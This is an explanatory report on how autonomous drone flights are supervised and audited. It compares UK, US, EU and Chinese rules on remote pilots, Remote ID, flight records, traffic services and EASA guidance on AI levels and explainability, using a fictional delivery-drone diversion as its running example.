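# Human oversight and regulatory audit of autonomous drone operations

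## How autonomous drones are supervised and inspected

A drone, or unmanned aircraft system, is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with the control station, radio links and software it needs to fly. Companies use drones to deliver parcels, survey land and inspect pipelines. On many of these flights, software steers the aircraft along its route, keeps it clear of traffic and picks a place to land if it can't complete the flight as planned. A supervisor watches one or more drones on a screen. The operator, such as a delivery company or a public body, is legally responsible for the flights. The two roles are separate, but a person who works alone may hold both.

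Most proposed uses of drones involve flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. On such a flight, the supervisor cannot keep the aircraft continuously in view with the naked eye. The supervisor follows the flight mainly through a screen, and a public authority learns about it afterwards largely from records. The oversight interface consists of the displays, controls, records and data links that serve these purposes.

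### From sensor to manoeuvre

*Article 2 Definitions*, the glossary of the UK regulation on drone flights, distinguishes the aircraft from the "command unit", the equipment for controlling or monitoring it remotely, and from the "C2 link service", a third party's communication service that carries command and control signals between the two. Many drones will also rely on outside data. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), which sets out the US aviation authority's plans for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, describes services that track nearby traffic, help drones avoid dangerous weather or supply avoidance manoeuvres. A drone may therefore turn because of information from a company that neither built nor operates it. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) calls for a single system integrator to take responsibility for the whole system,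 including ground stations and third-party services.

In flight, the drone repeats the same steps many times a second. Sensors and radio receivers collect data, and the software estimates where the drone is and what is near it. The software then compares possible manoeuvres and selects one, which the flight controls carry out. The Law Commission reported that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the term "high authority automated systems" for systems that evaluate data, select a course of action and implement it without human input.

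In a fictional example, a drone is carrying a parcel across a suburb when a helicopter lifts off from a hospital roof. The drone receives the helicopter's position by ADS-B, a radio system that many aircraft use to broadcast where they are. The drone's detect and avoid software projects both flight paths and predicts that the aircraft will pass too close. It abandons the delivery, chooses among the alternate landing sites that the operator loaded before take-off, and turns the drone towards the one it selected. The supervisor, who is also watching four other drones, gets an alert. Two minutes later the drone lands with the parcel still aboard. The example reflects the FAA's 2025 plans, which would require drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) to detect and yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, and to any aircraft arriving at or leaving a heliport.

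Some of the software in an autonomous drone follows rules written by engineers. For example, a rule might require the drone to turn away if its predicted distance to another aircraft falls below a set minimum. An inspector can read that rule and test it on either side of the threshold. Other functions are learned from examples, perhaps many thousands of images with and without helicopters, and their behaviour depends on the numerical settings produced by training. The inspector cannot read these settings as rules, and so has to judge from a sample of tests how the function will behave in untested conditions.

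That is why, as the Law Gazette reported, the Law Commission considers AI difficult to certify: it lacks predictability and explainability. The Commission still found the UK's certification framework sufficient for less advanced AI. In the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the final report of the same review, it expected no approvals of the more advanced kinds for at least a decade. (EASA, the European Union's aviation authority, has its own levels for grading AI by the human's remaining part in the work.)

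One drone can contain both learned software and fixed rules. For example, a learned camera function might detect helicopters and pass each detection to a fixed avoidance rule. If the camera function mistakes a bird for a helicopter, a log of the rule alone will show a correct response and hide the error, so anyone checking the decision also needs the camera image.

### Who can intervene

The operator of the delivery drone might configure it to propose the diversion and hover until the supervisor approves. This takes time, which is short when a helicopter is climbing towards the drone. The operator might instead let the drone turn at once and give the supervisor a control to cancel the diversion or select another site. The supervisor, who could only watch without that control, then has to notice a bad decision before it does harm.

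The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities, grades the automation of each drone function on a scale from 0 to 5. According to the Law Commission's description of the scale, software at Level 2 can advise on a manoeuvre. At Level 3, it performs the function while a human monitors and intervenes as required. At Level 4, the human does not need to monitor in real time and steps in after an alert. At Level 5, the human cannot intervene in real time. JARUS counts the machine as "in control" from Level 3 upwards.

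UK law sets a much higher threshold for calling a flight autonomous. *Article 2 Definitions* defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Under the statutory wording that the Law Commission quotes, a person who only watches an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time" is a remote pilot. So the delivery flight is remotely piloted if the supervisor can cancel the diversion, even if the supervisor never touches the controls.

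The CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* narrows the category further by excluding flights in which a drone automatically returns home after losing its control link, or follows pre-programmed instructions that the pilot can still interrupt. Any remotely piloted drone must cope with losing its link, so a stricter reading would make ordinary flights autonomous whenever the radio failed, although nobody can intervene during that time. A diversion around a moving helicopter while the link is down fits this guidance less clearly, because it responds to an emergency but follows a path that nobody programmed in advance.

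Many flights that companies and news outlets call autonomous would fail the UK test. In November 2026 the FAA authorised Skyways to fly beyond visual line of sight from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) described the aircraft as autonomous but did not mention whether anyone could turn it back, which would decide whether it counted as autonomous in UK law.

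Some respondents to the UK review, including companies, envisaged a new "flight supervisor" who would oversee many aircraft and intervene only in exceptional cases. The Law Commission concluded that such a person is already a remote pilot and recommended keeping the present definition. It found the two roles hard to tell apart, saw too little practical experience to define a new one, and wanted to stay consistent with the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. It wanted a sharp line mainly for accountability, so that someone holds the pilot's responsibilities as long as anyone can intervene.

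The word has a different meaning in the United States. The FAA applies it to individual tasks and considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. Its framework has four categories:

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot perform a task.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and stands ready to take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no supervision while it is operating, but it may not work in all conditions, and then the pilot performs the task.
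- **Autonomous** automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it must respond appropriately in every possible operating condition.

Under this scheme, the delivery drone could perform a task autonomously, such as a last-second swerve that no supervisor could fly by hand, during a flight that UK law treats as remotely piloted.

The UK definition is clear, but it is based on whether a person is *able* to intervene, and a cancel button formally meets that test. Whether the supervisor can use the button well depends on how soon the alert arrives, what the screen shows and how many other drones need attention in the same half minute.

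### Three users and their questions

The supervisor has seconds. According to the FAA, a pilot must be able to predict what the automated systems will do with enough time left to intervene, and the combined complexity of many automated tasks can itself become a significant risk. The agency also warns of over-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is a particular danger for someone who has watched a hundred diversions go well. During the diversion the supervisor would ask:

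- Where is the helicopter, and is the drone now moving away from it?
- Where will the drone land, is that site clear, and will the battery last?
- Does anyone need to act, and by when?
- If the supervisor cancels the diversion, what will the drone do next?

An authority has weeks or months, and a single safe diversion will seldom interest it much. It needs to know whether the operator's flights match what it approved, and whether small events add up to a problem. That calls for data that inspectors can compare across flights and operators. An inspector reviewing the case might ask:

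- How often do this operator's drones divert for traffic, and how often was there a real aircraft?
- Did the flight stay within its operational design domain, the stated conditions of weather, terrain and traffic in which the function is meant to work?
- Was the drone running the approved software, and who set the minimum distance from other aircraft?
- How many drones was the supervisor watching?
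- On which flights should a drone have diverted and failed to?

The last question is the hardest, because a log of diversions records only the times the software detected something. To find what it missed, an inspector needs an independent source, such as radar data or a helicopter pilot's report.

The accident investigator cares about one event and wants all of it. Suppose that the helicopter pilot had reported a near collision, or that the drone had struck someone at the alternate site. The investigator would have to reconstruct the flight second by second, from equipment that may be damaged and from companies that may face claims for damages. The questions would run:

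- When did data about the helicopter first reach the drone, and how long did the software take to respond?
- Was the reported position accurate? The FAA acknowledges that ADS-B equipment sometimes falls short of its specified performance.
- Which landing sites did the software reject, and on what grounds?
- What did the supervisor's screen show at each moment, and what did the supervisor do?
- Do the clocks in the drone, the control station and the helicopter agree, and could anyone have altered the files?

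A replay of the supervisor's screen would answer only some of these questions, so there is a case for keeping a decision record, a stored account of each automated decision. The Law Commission recommended mandatory flight data recorders for autonomous drone operations, so that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can learn from accidents and help prevent others. It made a related recommendation for remotely piloted aircraft that carry passengers. As worded, neither recommendation covers the delivery drone, which carries no passengers and falls short of the high legal bar for autonomy because its supervisor can intervene. Yet software made the important decision on its flight, and an investigator would have much the same questions about it as about a legally autonomous one.

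### Approving the design, approving the operator, and inspecting afterwards

A certification body (an authority or an organisation acting for one) may examine the drone's design and its operator separately. Design approval covers the aircraft, its control station and its software. For the delivery drone, the evidence would cover how reliably the detect and avoid function finds a helicopter and how much distance it keeps. Operator approval matters because even an excellent drone is a hazard if, for example, its operator has listed a school playground as an alternate landing site. This approval covers procedures, training, maintenance and the choice of routes and landing sites.

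In the UK, BVLOS flights need prior authorisation or certification from the CAA. For flights in the "specific" category, the middle of its three risk categories, the CAA sets conditions case by case. The Law Commission would also let it decide case by case how many drones one remote pilot may handle. In the United States, the FAA planned a more standardised process under a new rule, Part 108. Manufacturers of drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds would use industry standards to show that their designs are airworthy, and operators would apply for a permit or, for riskier flights, a certificate with heavier oversight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month.

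Automation makes the two approvals harder to separate. When a human pilot decides to divert, the operator is responsible for that pilot's training and procedures. When software decides, the manufacturer has supplied part of the judgement. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards organisation ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues argue that the operator should probably remain accountable, since it buys, configures and maintains the system. They make this conditional on the operator having some view of how the automation makes decisions and how changing the settings alters its behaviour, and on the manufacturer defining the system's limits. Several of the contributors work for companies that develop or operate such aircraft, and the paper leaves many of its questions open. Its suggestion for emergencies, which fits the delivery flight well, is that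 an operator could write contingency actions in advance and submit them to the authority as procedures. A diversion would then carry out a decision that people had already made and reviewed.

Once a drone is in service, inspectors continue to check whether the operator follows its procedures, whether the aircraft matches the approved design, and whether experience has exposed conditions that the designers did not foresee. The FAA intends to set audit schedules for drones according to risk, with fewer visits where the danger to the public is low. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a move to concentrate drone oversight in one division and plans for a specialised inspector workforce. According to the FAA, a manufacturer may build a model for only a few months before moving on to a new version. An inspector who visits a year after the approval may therefore find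 different aircraft, running different software, from those in the file.

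## What operating rules let supervisors and authorities see

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would help an inspector who finds newer software on a drone than its approval file describes to learn what changed and when. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it would require companies to keep configuration control records, which track the versions of an aircraft's parts and programs, as well as records of maintenance, training and mechanical problems. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025, together with a proposed Part 146 for companies that supply traffic data and similar services. For now, US operators need waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

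The final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent it on 10 July 2026 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Its contents were not yet public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). Ryan says the law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule. The FAA reopened comments in January 2026, in a notice again titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but only on right of way and electronic conspicuity, the means by which aircraft make themselves detectable to others. The recordkeeping and reporting duties had no second round of comment.

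### The people who oversee a flight under Part 108

Part 108 would create two jobs, operations supervisor and flight coordinator. Under proposed § 108.305, each operator would have an operations supervisor and give that person's name to the FAA when applying to fly. The flight coordinator's role is closer to that of the person watching the delivery drone's screen. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the coordinator would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not control the aircraft directly. For example, the coordinator might tell the drone to use another landing site and let the software work out how to get there.

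Neither person would need a pilot certificate, but both would undergo a Transportation Security Administration security check under § 108.335. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a drone training company, a flight coordinator would need five hours operating the specific make and model under supervision, then five hours in every 12 months to stay current. Requiring experience with the specific model makes some sense because controls and alerts differ between drones, but five hours of automated flight could pass without a diversion.

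The FAA would see more about the staff of operators that make riskier flights. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists the information that the proposal would require from applicants. Every applicant would describe its flights and supply its company manuals. Only applicants for a certificate, which covers riskier flights than a permit, would also have to submit a training programme, a safety management system and a plan for duty and rest hours.

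The proposal also calls for "simplified user interaction". Pilot Institute explains that the automation keeps the aircraft stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, and that the flight coordinator has limited access to the controls. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as the industry has come to rely on technology for safe flight.

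Many operators objected to this design. Industry groups told the FAA that it effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot, DLA Piper reported. According to DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute commented that the industry was not ready to move entirely to fully autonomous BVLOS flights and needed a route for other kinds.

Part 107, the existing rules for small drones, already allows a good deal of automation. A pilot supervising an automated flight must be able to change its route or altitude or order it to land immediately, according to Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a Remote Pilot Certificate with a Small UAS Rating*. None of these commands requires steering by hand, so the dispute is partly about which commands remain available on the pilot's screen. If the delivery drone is heading for an alternate site where children have started a football match, a command to choose another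 site would be much more useful than "land now", which could be dangerous.

Limiting the flight coordinator's commands also does not determine what information the coordinator gets. A screen with three large buttons could show the helicopter, the battery level and the condition of the landing site, or only a green light.

### What operators would record and report

An applicant for either approval would submit a recordkeeping plan under proposed § 108.40 and reporting procedures under § 108.45. The FAA could therefore object to a weak plan before the first flight. Once flying began, § 108.45 would require the operator to send the agency several kinds of information:

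- total flight hours and the make, model and series of each aircraft, with serial numbers and registrations
- interruption reports and service difficulty reports, which in aviation generally cover disrupted flights and defective equipment
- security occurrences, emergency conditions and other events

According to Holland & Knight, reportable events include unplanned or precautionary landings, security breaches, data service failures, and any event that causes more than $500 in property damage.

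A count of events means little without the number of hours flown. Suppose two operators each report 20 unplanned landings in a year. If one flew 2,000 hours and the other 40,000, the first had one unplanned landing every 100 hours and the second had one every 2,000. An inspector would have good reason to visit the first operator, although the cause might be a busy heliport on its route rather than a faulty drone.

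The delivery drone's diversion would probably count as an unplanned or precautionary landing, although an operator could argue that it had planned for the alternate site. Under Part 107, the same event could easily go unnoticed. Section 107.21(b) of the FAA (2022) regulations requires a pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency to send a written report only if the agency asks for one. Section 107.9 requires a report within ten days of a serious injury or more than $500 in damage to other people's property, but a harmless diversion involves neither.

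The proposed reports, like a log of diversions, would omit a helicopter that the drone never detected, because the operator would have no unplanned landing, damage or emergency to report.

The FAA would also have wide access to data that it does not routinely receive. A manufacturer would have to promise, in the declaration of compliance for its aircraft, to give the agency unrestricted access to its facilities and to all data and documentation on request (§ 108.715(b)). It would also make certain documents available to the aircraft's owner and to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and would run a continuing safety programme under § 108.740. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, an industry summary, lists inspection, recordkeeping and reporting among the proposal's requirements.

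This access could help an investigator a great deal, but it covers only records that exist. If the software stores the chosen landing site and discards the sites it rejected, the FAA can demand the file and still not learn why the drone passed over an empty field. How long data are kept also matters, because a fault that appears once in 50,000 flight hours may take years to show up in a small fleet. The FAA has not yet built the system that would hold personal information, so the privacy assessment leaves it to a later document to set how long the agency itself would keep that information.

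Separate US rules on accident reporting cover some drone accidents, including any that kill or seriously injure someone. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* sets out the general procedure, which requires a report to the NTSB within ten days of an accident. The initial notice must name the pilot-in-command and give the aircraft's position, the weather, the damage and the number of people aboard. These details suit a crewed aircraft, but for a drone they would establish where the accident happened without showing the software's role, which investigators would have to determine.

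Several organisations thought the FAA was asking for too much:

- Pilot Institute objected that the reporting and recordkeeping duties would burden operators and could favour large companies over small ones.
- The US Chamber of Commerce, as Beard (2025) reported in *U.S. Chamber calls on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements*, feared that operators might have to report every cybersecurity breach, even one with no connection to drone flights.
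- The American Gas Association (2025), whose members use drones around pipelines, wanted reports that would not reveal the locations of sensitive sites or confidential business information.

The FAA could easily resolve the Chamber's complaint by limiting the reporting duty to incidents that affect flight safety. Small operators' objection is harder to resolve. A monthly report may be tedious for a company with two drones, but a drone's risk to a helicopter is no lower because its owner has a small fleet. Automated reporting would reduce the work. Aloft, which sells airspace software and so has a commercial interest in automation, told the FAA that it already sends the agency "million-row spreadsheets every month" about one service and that this would not scale. An inspector would also struggle to find three unusual diversions in a million rows.

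The public would see little of this material. The FAA says its new system would share information externally only where the law requires. In the *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), the two groups reminded the agency that drone flights affect the people and communities beneath them. Someone living under a delivery route would have to rely mainly on the signal the drone broadcasts.

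### What Remote ID broadcasts and omits

Drones flying under Part 108 would have to carry lights and broadcast Remote ID, according to the FAA. Another part of the US regulations, Part 89, already sets out the content of the signal. At least once a second, a drone with built-in Remote ID sends:

- its serial number or a temporary session ID
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of its control station
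- the time, and an indication of any emergency status

Anyone within radio range can pick up this message with a suitable phone or receiver. Some older drones use an add-on module, which sends the take-off point instead of the control station's position and does not send an emergency status.

During the diversion, a person on the ground could use Remote ID to watch the delivery drone turn and descend. The message would not show that a helicopter had caused the turn, the planned landing site, whether software or a person had given the command, or how many other drones the supervisor was watching. The emergency field might not help, since a routine diversion around traffic may not count as an emergency. The control station's position is also of little use to a police officer under the drone if the supervisor is 300 miles away.

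Remote ID also has limits as evidence after the event. Part 89 accepts a horizontal position that is within 100 feet of the true one 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to identify the drone over a particular street, but people could still dispute how close it came to a collision. Part 89 also does not require the drone to store its broadcasts, so a record of them exists only if a nearby receiver made one.

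### Shared flight plans and the proposed Part 146

Traffic management services hold the drone's planned route, which Remote ID lacks. Their two main functions are strategic deconfliction, which arranges flights before take-off so that their planned paths do not conflict, and conformance monitoring, which checks during the flight whether each drone is keeping to its plan. Part 108 would require both for several categories of flight.

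The ASTM technical standard F3548 describes how such services can work together. The delivery drone's service describes its flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and compares them with the blocks that other operators' services have shared. If two flights would overlap in space and time, one operator can change its route or leave later. Once the plan is accepted, other services can find it when they plan flights nearby.

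During the flight, the service compares the drone's position with its reserved blocks. When the drone turns away from the helicopter and leaves those blocks, the service marks the flight as "nonconforming" and shares that status with services handling nearby flights. If the operator cannot bring the drone back within its plan, the status becomes "contingent", and the service shares the area where the drone might now fly. A neighbouring operator could then hold its own drone on the ground.

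That neighbour can use this information to keep clear without knowing the cause. An authority might need to know the cause, because a drone with a failed motor and a drone that sensibly avoids a helicopter can both leave their planned airspace in the same way. A monthly count of departures from plan would combine the two. The inspector would need data from the drone, or at least an honest note from the operator, to separate them.

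Part 146 would regulate the companies that provide these services. In *FAA Part 146*, an industry commentary, Smith describes them as suppliers of the digital tools, not pilots or operators. Each provider would first obtain a certificate for its organisation and then a separate authorisation for each service. For the certificate, it would document its training, reporting procedures, quality management and handling of changes. For each service, it would have to prove that it can meet stated performance requirements, work with other services and update its software by acceptable procedures. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that the requirements would vary with risk.

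Two of the proposed duties would particularly help an accident investigator. Providers would have to keep records of software revisions and of compliance and test data. They would also have to authenticate the data they exchange and use "non-repudiation" methods, which make it hard for a sender to deny that it sent a message. If a provider claimed that it warned the delivery drone about the helicopter ten seconds before the drone turned, a signed message with a reliable timestamp could support that account. The investigator would still need the drone's own log to learn whether the warning arrived and what the software did with it.

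Someone also has to be accountable for a late warning. The American Gas Association asked the FAA to define liability for these providers. The request is reasonable because the operator chose the service but may be unable to inspect the provider's software.

### European and UK rules

The European Union's main operating rules, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, leave some record-keeping requirements to each authorisation. For flights in the "specific" category, point UAS.SPEC.050 requires the operator to keep information on its operations for at least three years, including any unusual technical or operational occurrences and other data the authorisation requires. An authority could therefore require a particular operator to log automated decisions, while another authority might approve similar flights without such a log.

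Point UAS.SPEC.090 gives authorised inspectors access to the operator's facilities, aircraft, records and data, including when the operator has contracted work to another company. For autonomous operations, which have no remote pilot, the regulation requires the operator to allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks among its people following a set procedure.

A separate law on aviation occurrences, Regulation 376/2014, gives organisations 72 hours to report an event to the authority once they know about it. If they find an actual or potential safety risk, they must send preliminary results of their analysis within 30 days of the first report, and the final results normally within three months. Many minor drone events fall outside this law. An operator that had to analyse the delivery drone's diversion would need to work out why the drone turned, and would be partly guessing if the drone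 had saved only its track.

European Remote ID resembles the US version but adds the operator's registration number, so an authority can identify the responsible company directly from the signal. Drones in the classes that must broadcast Remote ID also send their serial number, position, height, course and speed.

Implementing Regulation 2021/664 requires operators to also obtain a flight authorisation through a traffic service in areas that a country designates as "U-space". The request includes the planned path in space and time and the emergency procedure for a lost control link. If the drone strays too far from the authorised flight, the service alerts its operator, other operators nearby, other traffic services and air traffic control. Providers keep their operational data for at least 30 days, or longer if an investigation needs them. Thirty days is enough for a reported collision,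 but the data could already be deleted when a complaint arrives six weeks after a near miss.

The UK kept the EU's operating and occurrence-reporting rules when it left and has since amended them, but the 72-hour reporting limit still applies. Remote ID became mandatory for several classes of new drone on 1 January 2026, with many older models due to follow in 2028. The EU adopted its U-space regulation after the UK left, so UK law has no equivalent duty to file each flight through a U-space service.

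The Law Commission recommended flight recorders to preserve data from legally autonomous drones, but their usefulness would depend on what they store. Traditional flight recorders store values such as altitude, speed and control positions. If a drone's software chose among landing sites, those values would show the turn and descent, but the recorder would need further entries to show, for example, that the software had considered a car park and rejected it because a sensor detected people there.

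### China's real-time reporting

In China, a 2019 rule of the Civil Aviation Administration, in force since May 2020, requires operators of light and small drones to send flight data, including position, altitude and speed, to the administration's traffic management system in real time. A national regulation on drone flights, in force since 1 January 2024, provides for a single government platform to monitor drones across the country. A mandatory product standard, GB 42590-2023, requires remote identification for micro, light and small drones.

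With Remote ID in the United States, an official who wants to follow the delivery drone has to be near it or get data from someone who is. In China, the data go to a government system, so the official doesn't have to be nearby. This makes it easier to spot a drone in the wrong place and to compare flights across operators. It also gives the state a detailed record of where people and companies fly.

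The 2024 regulation also gives authorities information before take-off. Small drones can fly in some low airspace without applying, but flights that drop articles or relay their control signals over the internet need approval, so a parcel service would usually have to apply. The application is due by noon on the day before the flight and covers the route, the take-off, landing and alternate sites, the aircraft's communication and surveillance capabilities, and the emergency procedures. An official could therefore check whether the delivery drone had diverted to a site listed in the application.

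The definitions of the smallest drones, "micro" and "light", also require, among other things, that a person can intervene in the drone's control at any time during the flight. This requirement resembles the UK's test for a remotely piloted flight, and neither depends on what the person can see.

### Whether any rule requires the reasons for a decision

The United States, the EU, the UK and China all require many drones to transmit their identity and position, and some of their rules also require the planned route or a report when something goes wrong. A decision record for the delivery drone would go further by including the helicopter data that the software received, the landing sites it considered, the software version, the action, the result and anything the supervisor did.

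The existing and proposed rules cover parts of this. Remote ID and China's flight data show what the drone did. An unplanned-landing report gives the result, and configuration records can identify the software version. Traffic services may hold some of the data that reached the drone. None of these provisions covers the landing sites the software rejected or why it preferred one site to another. Information about the supervisor's part is also easily lost. A report could correctly state that the supervisor did not intervene, without showing whether the alert had appeared in time.

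These missing data would matter under one of the FAA's own proposed rules. Proposed § 108.195(a)(2) would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions, including aircraft near airports and heliports and those in busier classes of airspace. Suppose a crop-spraying plane passes close to a drone over open farmland, and the drone does not turn. The drone should have yielded if the plane was broadcasting its position, but may have had priority if it was not. An inspector therefore has to know what the plane broadcast and what the drone received, and the proposed event reports do not specifically call for either. Ground receivers might have recorded the broadcast, but only the drone can provide a record of what it received.

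Authorities can sometimes find out why a drone acted as it did. An EU authority can write a logging duty into an authorisation, and the FAA could ask a manufacturer for its data. Both methods work only if an official anticipated the question or an engineer saved the answer. A general duty to log reasons calls for some caution because logs cost money to store, may expose sensitive sites, and cannot easily express the reasoning of a learned function. But these concerns don't justify discarding the inputs, the rejected options and the software version, which an ordinary program can save without recording an explanation.

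| Data item | Recipient | Timing | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, position, speed and control station location (US Remote ID) | Anyone with a receiver in range | At least once a second | No duty to store the broadcast |
| Flight hours, unplanned landings, security and other events (proposed § 108.45) | FAA | No deadline in the privacy assessment | FAA to set its own period for personal information later |
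| Maintenance, training and configuration records (proposed Part 108) | Companies keep them; FAA can inspect | Throughout operation | Mandatory, with no period in the privacy assessment |
| Rule broken in an emergency (US § 107.21) | FAA | On request | None in § 107.21 |
| Planned flight and departures from it (US traffic services) | Service provider and nearby operators' services | Before and during flight | No period in the privacy assessment |
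| Unusual occurrences and other operational data (EU specific category) | Operator keeps them; authority has access | As the authorisation requires | At least three years |
| Reportable safety occurrence (EU and UK) | National authority | Within 72 hours | Authority keeps it in an occurrence database |
| Flight authorisation and conformance data (EU U-space) | Service provider; alerts to nearby operators and air traffic control | Before and during flight | At least 30 days |
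| Position, altitude and speed (China) | Government traffic system | Real time | Held on the government system |
| Route, alternate sites and emergency procedures (China, where approval is needed) | Air traffic management body | By noon on the day before | Held by that body |
| Options rejected and reasons for an automated decision | No routine recipient | No general duty | No general duty |

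## What European guidance on AI in aviation asks for

EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) addresses the reasons for automated decisions more fully than the operating rules do. It covers what a supervisor should learn from a system during a flight and what an investigator should be able to learn afterwards. The guidance applies across aviation, and most of it is not yet law.

### Law, proposals and discussion papers

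The EU's AI Act is a binding general law on artificial intelligence, but it applies to drones only indirectly. EASA's concept papers are discussion papers. The current one, Issue 02 (EASA, March 2024), covers machine learning, in which software learns from examples. EASA says in the foreword that the paper's objectives are usable but are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

A company that wants approval for a design may still have to meet objectives from a concept paper, even if they appear in no regulation. EASA can apply the paper to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that deals with a particular issue in that project. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. In Britain, the CAA's *UK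 special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* cites Issue 01, the earlier version of EASA's paper.

EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025 as a step towards general rules. The notice contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations that the wider project would amend. Four of them are specific to drones or their traffic services: Regulation 2019/945 on drones as products, 2019/947 on their operation, 2024/1107 on airworthiness and 2021/664 on U-space.

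The November proposal is generic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit the framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. The second proposal would probably matter more to drone operators, since it could change the rules they already follow. But EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it described its recent AI work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

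| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Binding law, mostly indirect for aviation | High-risk AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in February 2026 | AI that assists people or works under their oversight |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026; not in EASA's September list | Changes to the rules for each part of aviation |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Discussion paper; EASA can apply it to a single project | Machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight |
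| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft discussion paper; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds more types of AI and flights with little or no human intervention |

### EASA's levels on a delivery drone

The main levels for grading AI come from EASA's September 2026 paper. An essay on Proposed Issue 03, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the finer divisions. On the delivery drone, they might look like this:

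- **Level 0:** The AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision. For example, it might sort the drone's camera images for storage.
- **Level 1:** The AI helps a person, who makes every decision. At Level 1A it might highlight a possible helicopter on the supervisor's screen. At Level 1B it might recommend a landing site.
- **Level 2:** The AI decides and acts under human oversight, and the person can override it at any moment. At Level 2A it helps the person reach the person's own goal. At Level 2B the two pursue a shared goal and both keep track of the situation.
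- **Level 3:** The AI has full authority to decide and act. At Level 3A a person at a distance can step in after an alert. At Level 3B no human takes part.

EASA's level numbers do not match the JARUS scale. At JARUS Level 3 a human monitors the function, while at EASA Level 3 the human may be absent. A manufacturer that advertises "Level 3 autonomy" should therefore say which scale it means.

The delivery drone is hard to classify. It turns away from the helicopter by itself and the supervisor can cancel the turn, which suggests Level 2. But the supervisor is watching five drones and may look at this one only when an alert sounds, which is much closer to Level 3A. The manufacturer would have a good reason to argue for Level 2, because NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

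EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". The answer would help an inspector choose between the levels. If supervisors usually find the right drone on the screen only after it has finished turning, their override comes too late to support a claim of Level 2.

The levels also apply only to AI. As the essay explains, Issue 03 covers machine learning and "symbolic" systems, which draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules. It does not treat a program as AI if engineers wrote every rule into the code. On the delivery drone, the guidance would cover a learned camera function but not a fixed avoidance rule by itself. The camera function is unlikely to be Level 0, even if no person sees its output, because each detection can make the aircraft turn.

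This boundary makes sense for engineers but is less helpful to the supervisor, who needs to know where the drone is going whether or not its software learned from examples.

### Explanations for supervisors and investigators

EASA uses "explainability" to mean a system's ability to give people enough information about how it reached a result. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* distinguishes two kinds by their audience. Operational explainability gives the system's user the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a deeper technical account.

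Issue 02 covers operational explainability in section C.4.1, under human factors. Section C.3.2, under AI assurance, covers "Development & post-ops AI explainability", where "post-ops" means after the operation. Other human factors sections cover teamwork between people and AI (C.4.2), the style of the interface (C.4.3), errors (C.4.4) and failures (C.4.5).

During the diversion, an operational explanation could be one line on the screen: "Helicopter ahead and climbing. Landing at site B in 90 seconds." The supervisor could check that against the map and decide whether to cancel. If the screen showed the camera function's internal calculations instead, reading them would take up most of those 90 seconds.

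An investigator has time to study the calculations and needs the data behind them. Even a good on-screen message cannot replace the technical record, because it may clearly explain a bad decision, such as one the drone made after mistaking a bird for a helicopter.

EASA lists training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as aspects of the human role. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Recovery is easy to overlook. After a cancelled diversion, for example, the drone might hover, continue to the customer or turn back towards the helicopter.

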